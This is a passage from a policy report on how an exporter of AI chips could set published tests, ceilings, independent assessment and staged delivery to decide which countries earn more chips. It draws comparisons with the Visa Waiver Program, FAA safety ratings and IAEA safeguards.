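Letting countries retake tests helps those that failed through bad luck, but it also gives a country that should fail more chances to pass. A country with one weakness might have a 10 percent chance of passing the test that should catch it. If it can try five times, its chance of passing at least once rises to 41 percent. It is better to judge a country on all its recent results than on its best one.

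Another drawback is that A gets nothing for fixing its security until it has fixed its enforcement too. The exporter can reduce this problem by offering a small reward for passing each test, such as faster licensing decisions, and reserving larger quantities of chips for countries that pass them all.

Marks out of 10 are useful for an illustration, but a real regime would do better without them. A minister can see what to fix, and an outsider can check the result, if the regime reports that "providers refused 27 of 30 disguised applicants" rather than giving cloud checks a 6.

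### Minimums with a ceiling

The third method applies the minimums first and then caps the compute that any country can receive, because good conduct today doesn't limit the damage a powerful country could do later. If the cap is 100,000 H100s and C wants 200,000, C receives 100,000 despite having the best marks in the table. B, once corrected, might want only 20,000 and would receive all of them.

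C could reasonably complain that its 9 for security gained it nothing. The exporter can respond by setting two thresholds. A country with at least 5 on every test could receive up to half the ceiling, and one with at least 7 on every test could receive all of it. C would qualify for the whole amount, while B could receive only up to 50,000 until it raised its diversion mark from 6 to 7.

C's government could get around its ceiling by paying for data centers in a friendly neighbor that has hardly used its own limit, then renting the computing power back. To prevent this, the exporter has to count chips against both the country where they are located and the country whose government or companies control their use.

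The exporter may also cheat by raising an unpublished ceiling for a friendly country. The United States has set no public ceiling in its Gulf agreements, so nobody can tell whether it has done this. Minimums with a published ceiling is the best of the three methods because it is the only one that deals with both a country's weakest point and the possibility that the exporter has misjudged that country's government.

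### Should the exporter publish its price?

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (May 2025) recommended that the United States say openly that countries could move into the top group. The January 2025 rule had mentioned deals that would raise a country's limit, but not a move into that group. The paper advised against specifying the exact reforms required, because leaving them unstated would preserve bargaining power. It argued that announcing the possibility of promotion would show foreign governments that an attractive offer could bring much better access, and that fewer countries would then believe the United States meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

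The first half of this advice is right, but the second half overlooks how a finance ministry weighs the cost of reforms against an uncertain benefit. Suppose that a new customs system and a team of investigators would cost a government $300 million, and that promotion would be worth $1 billion to it. If it thinks the reforms have a 25 percent chance of satisfying Washington, their expected benefit is $250 million, so it won't start. If published terms raise that chance to 90 percent, the expected benefit is $900 million. Secrecy also lets the exporter demand more after the government has spent the money, and a careful government will expect this.

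There is still a decent case for negotiation, because a published minimum tends to become the most that anyone does, and some governments would have offered more. Governments also sometimes act without published terms. Two days after BIS released its November 2026 rule, CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to help with inspections. On the same day, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments would work on continued "trusted access" to American technology. But Singapore had just lost something it wanted back, and admitting inspectors costs much less than building a customs system.

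CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gave nearly the opposite advice to Carnegie's. It recommended clear graduation requirements and, if full top-group status was out of reach, a new "Tier 2A" with larger allocations and quicker approval for validated companies. Its author, Barath Harithas, thought that telling a country it would never have won was very different from forbidding it to try. He expected countries in the middle group to comply in public while slowly building an alternative with their own mid-range chips and open models from China.

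Tier 2A was meant for countries that had large AI investments at risk of being stranded and that agreed to strengthen export-control enforcement. The first condition favors countries that built early, regardless of their conduct. The second is relevant, but CSIS, which called for clear requirements, did not specify how to measure it.

CSIS also suggested revising the limits every year. By its figures, an allocation of 50,000 H100s equals about 13,200 of the newer GB300s in total computing power. That amount would become a smaller share of the world's supply as everyone else bought more. A government planning a five-year reform needs to know whether the reward will shrink in this way before the government receives it.

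When the terms of access are negotiated, security also has to compete with everything else an exporter wants. Carnegie warned against exchanging cutting-edge chips for purchases of American soybeans, yet its own suggestions for a bargain with India included lower trade barriers and a switch from Russian to American oil and gas, alongside a crackdown on chip smuggling. An Indian negotiator could offer the oil contract without agreeing to the crackdown. Carnegie also doubted that the State and Commerce Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals.

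### What Washington asked of Malaysia and the EU

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025; text from the American Presidency Project), signed on 26 October 2025, shows how this works in practice. It requires Malaysia to align its policy with unilateral US export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undercutting them. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting dealings with firms on US blacklists and explore a way to screen foreign investment for security risks.

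In return, if the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. Malaysia's commitment covers all American export controls, including those on chips, while the United States takes on no obligation and specifies no number of chips or date.

The same document limits Malaysia's freedom to restrict the names of American cheeses, bars digital taxes that discriminate against American companies, and has Malaysia facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. It also requires Malaysia to match certain American measures on shipbuilding. A Malaysian minister who wanted money for customs inspectors would have had to defend all of these terms.

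Zafrul, then trade minister, had to defend the US trade pact. He told lawmakers that some people were saying Malaysia had "surrendered our necks", according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The most disputed clause concerned American import restrictions on other countries. Zafrul said it required Malaysia only to discuss them and to act if necessary. Under the text, Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for one. A promotion test can't rest on a clause that allows both readings, because no assessor could determine whether Malaysia had complied.

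Less than thirteen months after the signing, BIS imposed its license requirement on Malaysia. In the summary of its rule, BIS wrote that Malaysia and the four other countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but it did not say what a normal risk was or how far a country would have to reduce its own. Washington had made almost no promises and broke none, and Malaysia's controls did have serious gaps. Still, other governments will notice that signing gave Malaysia little protection.

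Malaysia has been trying to find out the terms since then. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on data-center services for third parties. Johari is also negotiating tariffs and wants to keep the overall rate on Malaysian goods at or below 19 percent. Those talks will run into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). The two governments can easily trade a concession on one subject for a concession on the other.

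Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December 2026 about a further American condition, under which chips that American companies produce in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was prepared to accept this for American companies but for no one else. The condition might keep some chips out of China, but it would also prevent sales to Germany and would do nothing about Nvidia servers that disappear from a data center in Johor.

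The European Union accepted a similar exchange in August 2025. In the European Commission's *Joint statement United States European Union framework agreement* (2025), the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". At roughly $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's figures, $40 billion would buy 1.6 million H100s, 32 times the January 2025 allocation for an ordinary middle-group country.

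Neither side defined the security requirements nearly that precisely. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, an analysis from a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that Washington promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports once the EU had its safeguards in place. CEPA reads even the purchase figure as a commitment that could run well past 2028, and thinks that meeting it sooner would require larger EU budgets or counting member states' own purchases.

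Export Compliance Daily's *USEU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) read the statement as suggesting that the United States would hold back the chips until the EU improved its safeguards. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rules at the time. BIS had stopped enforcing the January 2025 tiers and most European buyers needed no license, so the EU was apparently offering reforms in exchange for access it largely had.

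An exporter can publish some criteria and negotiate others. It should publish the security tests and the reward for passing them, because it wants as many governments as possible to make those reforms. It can negotiate over investment, tariffs, soybean purchases or Chinese ownership in a separate agreement that offers a different benefit. A country that passed the security tests would then be promoted regardless of how those negotiations went.

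### A numerical bar for countries: the Visa Waiver Program

The United States already uses a published number to judge countries for its Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of designated countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa. The best-known condition for designation is that American consular officers refuse fewer than 3 percent of the country's applicants for visitor visas.

A country with a low refusal rate must also take back citizens whom the United States deports, according to the National Law Review's summary of the statute. It must issue passports with electronic chips, report lost and stolen passports, share information about dangerous travelers and let Americans visit without a visa. The program therefore sets a minimum for each requirement, and a country can't make up for a bad record on deportations with excellent passports.

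Romania had been a candidate for the US Visa Waiver Program since 2005. Guerra (2025) reports in *Romania was removed from the Visa Waiver Program* that the country got its visa refusal rate below 3 percent in fiscal year 2024. The outgoing Biden administration admitted it on 9 January 2025. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Announces the Rescission of Romania’s Designation into the Visa Waiver Program* (2025), the Trump administration paused the admission on 25 March and canceled it on 2 May, citing border and immigration security.

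By Guerra's account of the rule, a country needs a refusal rate below 3 percent either in one year or on average over two. Romania had therefore passed, though Guerra calls it "technically ineligible" because its two-year average was still above 3 percent. The refusal rate also can't explain the reversal, because it is an annual figure and the 2024 result was the latest full-year one in both January and May.

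The other evidence was mixed. American border officials encountered only 22 Romanians in March 2025, but immigration officers had arrested 2,025 Romanians over five fiscal years, more than any other European nationality. Guerra thinks relations with Romania probably influenced both administrations. Romania's constitutional court had annulled a presidential election in December 2024 over suspected Russian interference. Trump's allies condemned the annulment, and Washington had pressed for the release of two pro-Trump influencers held in Romania on trafficking charges. The US cancellation came two days before the rerun of the election.

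In 2023 the United States cut the validity of Hungarians' travel authorizations because of doubts about how Hungary issued passports. The Embassy of Hungary in Washington's *DHS Removes Restrictions on Hungary's Designation in the Visa Waiver Program* announced the return of two-year, multiple-entry authorizations after 30 September 2025. Guerra lists Hungary among the six members whose visitors had an overstay rate at least as high as Romania's 1.01 percent. The two cases involved different concerns, but a Romanian official might understandably think that friendship with the United States mattered more than overstay rates.

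The law allows this because the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" designate a country that meets the requirements (Department of Homeland Security, 2025), and so may also decline to. A government therefore knows what number it must reach but not whether reaching it will earn designation. A chip regime needs a stronger promise, under which a country that passes receives the reward unless the exporter cites a published ground for refusing.

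The visa refusal rate is also a poor measure. American officials make the refusals, so a country can behave well and still fail because a consulate is strict. A government can also lower the rate without changing how its travelers behave. If consuls refuse 3,500 of 100,000 applicants, the rate is 3.5 percent. If the government then persuades another 20,000 well-off people with no particular travel plans to apply, and the consuls approve them all, the rate falls to 2.9 percent. Some analysts prefer the overstay rate, which measures what visitors did. For the same reason, an exporter shouldn't judge a country by how many of its chip license applications the exporter itself has refused.

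Candidates can even suffer for the examiner's failings. The Secretary could once waive the 3 percent requirement under certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* records that this power lapsed on 1 July 2009 because the department had not built a biometric system to check travelers leaving the country, a failure that no candidate could fix.

Exporters should compare a candidate's figures with those of existing members, as happened in the argument over Romania. Before publishing a bar for chips, an exporter should run the tests in two or three countries it already trusts. If Germany or Japan would fail, either the bar is too high or the trust is misplaced, and the exporter needs to know which.

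### Drafting a criterion

A threshold should be based on the harm that missing chips could do. If 3 percent of a country's 50,000 H100s are missing, someone else has 1,500 of them. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would need more than five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which an exporter could probably tolerate. In a country with 300,000 H100s, the same 3 percent is 9,000 chips, which could finish the run in under 11 months. The share of chips a country must account for therefore has to rise with its stock. To keep the possible loss at 1,500 chips, the larger country would have to account for 99.5 percent, which takes about 600 random checks with no unexplained gaps.

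The period over which checks are counted matters nearly as much. With 300 checks a year, a country can show that at least 97 percent of its servers are accounted for if inspectors find no more than three unexplained gaps. A fairly honest country that is missing 1 percent of its servers has a 65 percent chance of passing in one year, but only a 42 percent chance of passing two years in a row. If the exporter instead pools the two years, which takes the inspectors no extra work, the country can have up to ten gaps in 600 checks, and its chance of passing rises to 96 percent. A country missing 3 percent would pass this pooled test only about 3 percent of the time.

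The draft below covers diversion and would stand beside separate minimums for enforcement, cloud checks and security.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of AI servers on the country's import registry that are accounted for. A server counts if an inspector finds it, a recent timing check places it in the country, or documents prove its lawful export or destruction. The score is the lowest share consistent with the checks at 95 percent confidence. |
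| Threshold | 97 percent for a country with up to 50,000 H100-equivalents. For a larger stock, the percentage that keeps possible losses to 1,500 H100-equivalents. |
| Evidence | Inspectors draw at least 600 servers at random from the full registry and read the serial numbers on site. Owners have five working days to produce an absent server or its papers. Losses that the government or owner reported first do not count as gaps, up to 2 percent of the stock a year. |
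| Period | Two consecutive years, with half the checks in each and the results pooled. A country that fails can apply again after 12 months, using its latest two years. |
| Reward | Licensing decisions within 30 days. If the country also meets the other three minimums, its limit rises by 25,000 H100-equivalents a year until it reaches the published ceiling. |

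## Choosing who judges and how evidence is verified

Even a criterion as exact as "97 percent of servers accounted for" takes considerable judgment to apply. Someone has to decide whether a repair invoice explains a missing server, or whether a site that cited a gas leak when it turned inspectors away actually had one. The exporting government could decide such questions itself, decide them jointly with a group of supplier and partner states, or leave them to an international body.

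| Judge | Information it has | Interest in the answer | How an applicant could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting government | License files, sellers' records, its own intelligence | Wants sales, allies and investment; fears blame for leaks | Diplomacy, unless the exporter creates a procedure |
| Supplier and partner states | Customs data from several countries | Some members compete with the applicant | Only if the members agree on a procedure |
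| International body | Its own inspections, plus whatever states and companies give it | Little to sell, but its members lobby it | A written reply, then an appeal to its board |

### The exporting government

The exporting government usually knows the most. BIS has the license applications, and it can ask American chipmakers for their sales records and draw on American intelligence. But it has few people to check any of this on the ground.

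The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before the goods shipped and 1,786 afterward, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them. There were 11 of these officers in 2025, according to an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), so each averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week. Many officers cover several countries, and the checks include everything BIS controls, not just chips.

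Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, gave Congress a higher figure of 25 enforcement officials overseas in *FY27 BIS Budget*, which may include other jobs or recent hires. Kessler said that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 65 officials abroad. The request would raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, reports a budget of $235 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2026 and a request for $450 million for 2027. At $25,000 per H100, the 2026 budget would buy about 9,400 of the chips BIS is trying to track.

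Assessing candidates properly would add to this workload, but perhaps by less than expected. If ten candidate countries each had 30 data centers, inspectors could locate every server in their random samples with at most 300 site visits a year. That is about a sixth of the checks BIS already makes, though each visit would take longer. The faster licensing offered as a reward in the draft criterion might be a bigger strain. BIS would have to process applications in 30 days, compared with an average of 62 days in 2025, a year that included a 43-day government shutdown.

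BIS also has an interest in the result. In its annual report, it lists the technology agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia among its achievements and says it played an important role in negotiating them. Officials who have just negotiated a deal will be reluctant to find that the partner fails the test. They also face pressure to refuse, because an official may lose a career over smuggled chips but rarely over an unnecessary refusal.

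A foreign government has no set way to respond to an assessment by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if the assessment is wrong. According to the House amendment, inconclusive or failed end-use checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists by mistake. A country assessment that relied on the same checks could be wrong for the same reason.

### A group of suppliers and partners

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest to a ready-made club. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. ITIF describes the declaration as a framework for strengthening critical supply chains and coordinating on economic security. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI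 declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Neither description includes a duty to stop chip smuggling.

Countries evidently join Pax Silica by signing its declaration. ITIF mentions no test that a country has to pass first. MLex reports ten new signatories in one week of June 2026, the same week as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). That would be fast if inspectors had to approve each one. BIS doesn't seem to treat membership as proof of good controls, since its rule of 19 November 2026 named Singapore, a founding member, as a diversion risk.

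Pax Silica could still become useful for verification. The National (2026) reports plans for a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship high-value AI products through Panama. If the pass recorded serial numbers, members could compare what left one port with what arrived at the next, which no single customs service can do.

A group would also make it harder for one government to trade a good assessment for an oil contract. But members would have their own interests: Singapore competes with Malaysia for data centers, so it would have a commercial reason to find fault with Malaysian customs. Requiring unanimity would make this worse. If each of 25 members had a 2 percent chance of objecting for some unrelated reason, the chance of at least one blocking the applicant would be about 40 percent. A two-thirds vote would avoid most of these vetoes, and members with a direct commercial stake should sit out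 the vote. Even then, the group could not make the United States issue a license.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for an international judge, an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each country's regulator to deal with its companies.

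1. Leading regulators agree on minimum standards, and a group of willing states sets up the IAIO.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. As an example, the proposal has countries license AI models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than 1,000 chips. Data centers would have to account for the chips they buy and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.
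3. The IAIO examines whether the country has passed the laws and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips to them.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

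The fifth step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator usually also hurts the government that does it, so each government waits for another to act. If every participating country has already written the restrictions into its law, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare the violator has to change its law. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

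Trade restrictions on chips would be much easier to enforce than the import ban because chips have to be physically shipped. A customs officer can't look at a car and tell whether its designers used a model trained in an uncertified country.

The IAIO could inspect companies in a small state directly if the government asked, but the government would still be responsible for punishing them. A country with two data centers might find this cheaper than training its own inspectors.

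Control of the organization is the difficult part. Trager and colleagues expected that some powerful states might use its monitoring to learn about rivals' leading companies. They suggested reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, balanced by seats for other countries. China would presumably get one of the reserved seats, and it is hard to imagine Washington letting a board with a Chinese member decide who may buy Nvidia's chips. The proposal doesn't require that, because certification would be a condition for exports but probably not a sufficient one, so an exporter could still refuse a certified country.

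The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A certificate would therefore provide no evidence about the recipient's armed forces, a major concern for an exporter sending chips in bulk.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, March 2024) repeats this design. Governments have not created an IAIO, so the best evidence on how to judge a country comes from other fields.

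### How the United States rates aviation regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, rates countries instead of airlines. It assesses whether a country's aviation authority supervises its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* describes two ratings: Category 1 for countries that meet the standards, and Category 2 for those that don't because they lack, for example, the necessary laws, enough trained inspectors or proper records of the airlines they have certified.

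The FAA set out its current procedure in the Federal Register (2022). The agency reviews the risk in every rated country at least once a year, using complaints, inspections of aircraft on the ground and ICAO's own audits. If it has concerns, it may raise them informally before starting a formal assessment. It asks the country to complete a checklist in advance, carries out the assessment and sends the country any findings of noncompliance. The country can then show what it has corrected. In the final discussions, the two sides mark each finding as open or closed and sign the record. A country that ends up in Category 2 gets a plan for correcting its failings and can ask for another assessment.

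Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States can continue at current levels under closer surveillance, but they can't add services with their own aircraft. The country's other airlines can't start flying there unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised carrier. American airlines can't sell seats under their own names on flights operated by the country's airlines.

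The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in 2015, partly because the country was short of technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A reassessment that began in November 2024 produced 36 findings. The final assessment ran from 10 to 12 March 2025, and officials from both countries signed the record on the last day, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The FAA announced Thailand's return to Category 1 on 22 April. Mexico recovered faster, losing Category 1 in May 2021 and regaining it on 14 September 2023, after American experts had visited several times to help, according to FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

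The United States is the sole judge here, as it is for chips, but the ratings don't appear to depend on its diplomatic relationships. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2. It probably helps that the FAA didn't invent the standards and that the assessed country signs the same record of findings as its assessors.

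The FAA's results are less impressive than they look because it drops countries from its list after a period of inactivity, which it shortened in 2022 from four years to two. In 1994 the FAA reported that two-thirds of the authorities it had first assessed had deficiencies, and by 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1. The 90 percent leaves out countries that were dropped after they gave up on flying to the United States.

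No international body sets standards for chips as ICAO does for aviation, so an exporter that wants its assessments to be as credible as aviation ones has to agree on standards with other governments first, or at least publish its own before anyone applies. Weak oversight is also harder to detect for chips. A plane crash leads to an investigation that may expose a weak regulator, but a smuggled server may go unnoticed for years.

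### What the IAEA concludes about a country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Each year it draws a conclusion about every country with an inspection agreement. The most favorable, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

Only a country with both a comprehensive inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, can receive the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency must first complete all its evaluations and find no sign of diverted declared material, secret production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

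The IAEA can't search a whole country for a secret plant, so it works out how that country could get bomb material and looks for evidence of each step. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, give the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. Inspectors can watch the declared plant and reactor, take environmental samples at research buildings and read the country's scientific papers for signs of the hidden steps. A chip assessor could similarly list the ways a barred company might get computing power in the country, such as a re-export through a free-trade zone or a lease through a shell company, and look for evidence of each.

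The IAEA can relax routine inspection once it has drawn the broader conclusion. Diverted uranium generally needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, so the more confident inspectors are that a country has no hidden plant to do this, the less closely they need to watch the declared stock. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to chips, because a diverted server can be used without further processing, quite possibly in another country. An exporter should therefore be slower to cut back on counting servers than the IAEA is to reduce uranium inspections.

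Signing both agreements is not enough for a country to receive the IAEA's broader conclusion. In 2024, 137 countries had both in force, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

The IAEA has to draw the broader conclusion again every year, so a country can lose it if there are new signs of secret work or if inspectors can't finish their job. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union regretted that the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine. Conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some of its material, though they had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. In Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion at all about previously declared material at several sites, which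 the EU attributed to Iran's lack of cooperation. The agency also no longer draws any conclusion for countries with small nuclear programs that still use the original version of a protocol it revised in 2005 (IAEA, 2025).

A chip regime needs a similar result between pass and fail. If a flood closes half of a country's data centers in the month of the inspection, assessors should record "not determined" and give the reason. The exporter would still have no evidence to justify sending more chips, but the result would not imply that the country had lost any.

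### Separating the facts from the decision

For now the exporting government should decide on promotion, mainly because nobody can force it to issue a license. To establish the facts, it could appoint a team of assessors that includes its own inspectors, inspectors from a partner country without a commercial stake, and at least one expert whom the applicant has accepted. The officials who negotiate investment and tariffs should have no part in the team's work.

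The exporter would give up some flexibility, since refusing a country that its own team had passed would be awkward. But it would gain inspectors it doesn't have to pay for and a finding that other governments are more likely to believe. If several countries sold advanced AI chips, the case for an international body would be stronger, because an applicant would otherwise need a separate assessment for each supplier.

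### The assessment file

The team should keep one file per applicant and show the applicant everything in it except intelligence and other companies' trade secrets.

| Part of the file | Who provides it | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Applicant | Compare laws, budgets and case records with the published criteria |
| Chip records | Applicant's import registry | Draw the random sample of servers |
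| Supplier data | Chipmakers, server makers and distributors | Look for servers missing from the registry |
| Site visits | The team, with local officials present | Find the sampled servers and test site security |
| Intelligence | Exporting and partner governments | Choose extra sites to visit |
| Reply | Applicant | Correct errors and close findings |
| Published summary | The team | Report the results and what remains open |

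The inspection team has to reconcile suppliers' shipping records with the country's registry before it draws a random sample of servers to check. If suppliers' records show 6,400 AI servers shipped to a country whose registry lists 6,250, a sample drawn from the registry could never include the other 150 servers, which hold 1,200 chips between them. Any server that nobody can account for should count as missing. The team should ask suppliers for serial numbers and delivery addresses, not for their opinion of the customer, because they have an interest in keeping that customer's business.

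After the site visits, the team sends the applicant its draft findings and the evidence for each. The applicant could have 60 days to reply, for example by producing a customs form the team overlooked or showing that two companies with similar names are unrelated. The two sides then meet, mark each finding as open or closed and sign the record, as the FAA and its counterparts do. An applicant that still disagrees can attach its objection.

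The meeting will not settle every dispute. A panel of three, with one member chosen by each side and a third whom both accept, could decide questions of fact, such as whether an export permit was genuine, within another 60 days. It should not be able to order a promotion, because no exporter would agree to that in advance.

### Intelligence the applicant can't see

The exporter's intelligence agency might hear that a data center in the applicant country has passed 2,000 H100s to a barred company. If the exporter refuses promotion without giving this reason, the applicant can't tell whether the refusal is based on a real warning or is just an excuse. Its police also can't investigate the site, and its diplomats can't correct the agency if it has confused two buildings.

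Governments share sensitive information with the IAEA too. The IAEA (2014) told its members that it validates information from third parties and, where appropriate, asks the state concerned to clarify. But Hibbs and colleagues report that some states feared biased and politically motivated conclusions, and recommend that the agency explain to its members how it corroborates such information.

For chips, intelligence is best used to decide where to look. The team can add the suspected data center to its list of visits, along with several others so that the choice doesn't reveal the source. Both sides can then examine the evidence it finds there. A diversion large enough to make a country fail the 97 percent standard should show up in the random checks anyway, so the exporter will seldom need secret evidence to prove one.

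Inspections are less helpful when the intelligence concerns a disguised cloud customer or the government's own plans, because every server will still be in its rack. In those cases, the exporter should share what it believes without revealing the source. For example, "We believe that a customer renting more than 500 H100s in Johor has a hidden Chinese parent" gives the local supervisor enough to start investigating and reveals little about how anyone found out.

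Sometimes even that would expose an informant. British courts face this problem in some national security cases and use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it for the person affected. A chip regime could appoint someone similar from a list that both governments had approved. Special advocates generally can't discuss the secret material with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it, but a cleared reviewer could still notice that a claim rests on a single source or on a report from three years ago.

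If the exporter can't disclose any of its evidence, it should be able to postpone the decision once, for perhaps six months, while it looks for evidence it can show. After that it should either promote the country or refuse on openly political grounds and leave the test results unchanged. The obvious drawback is that the exporter may have to publish good marks for a country it privately believes is cheating. But it wouldn't have to send that country any chips, and a published mark that secret evidence could change would be worth little to the governments that had tried to earn it.

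The summary should give the result of each test, the number of checks and unexplained gaps, any unresolved findings, and the applicant's reply. It should also state whether undisclosed intelligence affected the decision and how uncertain the results are. It should leave out customers' names and anything that would help a thief, such as which data centers have no night guard. The exporter should agree to publication before the assessment starts, because a government that dislikes the result may otherwise keep it private. Even at the IAEA, publication seems to need a request. In its written statement *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asks the agency to publish its 2025 conclusions and the background to them.

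## Reviewing, suspending and reversing a promotion

Even with careful assessors, an exporter will sometimes promote a country and regret it. Reversing the promotion achieves less than refusing it would have, because the chips already delivered keep working.

### What demotion stops

Demotion moves a country to worse terms of access. It stops new chips, and the exporter can extend it to spare parts, repairs, technical support and software updates. Morrison Foerster notes, for example, that the license requirements of November 2026 cover related software and technology as well as chips. But an operator that loses support can keep running the software it has, take parts from dead servers and put up with more faults.

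The penalty therefore depends on how much the country still wants to buy. BIS has threatened to restrict future exports to data centers that keep serving barred customers without a license. A company with a half-built site has to take that threat seriously, but one that has finished buying can ignore it for years.

Chipmakers could build chips that stop working unless the maker renews a digital permit every month, which would make demotion much stronger. But anyone who stole the maker's signing key could then shut down a country's data centers. Few governments would run hospitals or banks on such machines.

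An exporting country can also threaten to restrict other trade. BIS lists import restrictions, blacklisting and temporary export bans among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International, so import restrictions could hurt Malaysia more than losing AI chips would. But these restrictions would mostly hurt factories that have nothing to do with smuggled servers, and such a large threat is hard to believe when the breach is small.

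### Delivery all at once or in portions

Suppose a country has 50,000 H100-equivalents and the exporter raises the country's limit to 100,000. The exporter approves the whole increase at once, and suppliers deliver 5,000 a month. After six months the country has 80,000, and inspectors discover that a ministry has been lending servers to a blacklisted company. The exporter can block the remaining 20,000, but the country keeps the 30,000 that have already arrived.

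Suppose the exporter instead divides the same increase into four yearly portions of 12,500. It releases the first on promotion, after the initial assessment, and each of the others only after a further review. Six months after promotion, the country has 62,500.

| When inspectors find the breach after six months | All at once | Yearly portions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 80,000 | 62,500 |
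| Extra chips it keeps | 30,000 | 12,500 |
| Chips the exporter can still withhold | 20,000 | 37,500 |
| Time until the stock falls back to 50,000 | 3 years | 15 months |

The last row assumes the exporter sends no replacements, the original 50,000 chips wear out at 10,000 a year, and the new ones last at least three years. A government that runs old chips longer would keep its advantage longer.

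Delivering chips in portions helps less if the breach comes late. On the yearly schedule, the country would reach 80,000 chips in its third year, and the exporter would again have only 20,000 left to withhold. But by then the country would have had two reviews since its promotion. If each had a 60 percent chance of catching a breach already under way, only 16 percent of such breaches would escape both. The reviews would find no breach, however, if a government complied for two years and then changed its mind.

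This protection makes honest countries wait. Renting out 12,500 chips all year at $2 an hour per chip brings in $219 million, so delaying one portion by a year costs its owners up to that much. The exporter could shorten the interval to six months for a country with a long clean record.

### Probation, reviews and graded responses

A promoted country should stay on probation until it passes a review with the last portion in place, which takes four years in this example. During probation, assessors would review the country every year, using the latest two years of random checks. Afterward, a full review every two years should be enough, as long as the random checks continue.

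The agreement should set the review dates. If the exporter misses one by more than 60 days, inspectors from a partner country should complete the review. Otherwise, a shortage of American inspectors would in effect demote a country without notice.

Some events shouldn't wait for the next date. Any of these should start an early review:

- Inspectors find four or more unexplained gaps in a quarter's 75 random checks.
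- Police or inspectors confirm that one scheme diverted more than 500 chips.
- The government turns inspectors away twice in a year.
- Officials seize servers, or suspend the laws that protect data centers.
- The government knew about a large loss or theft and concealed it.

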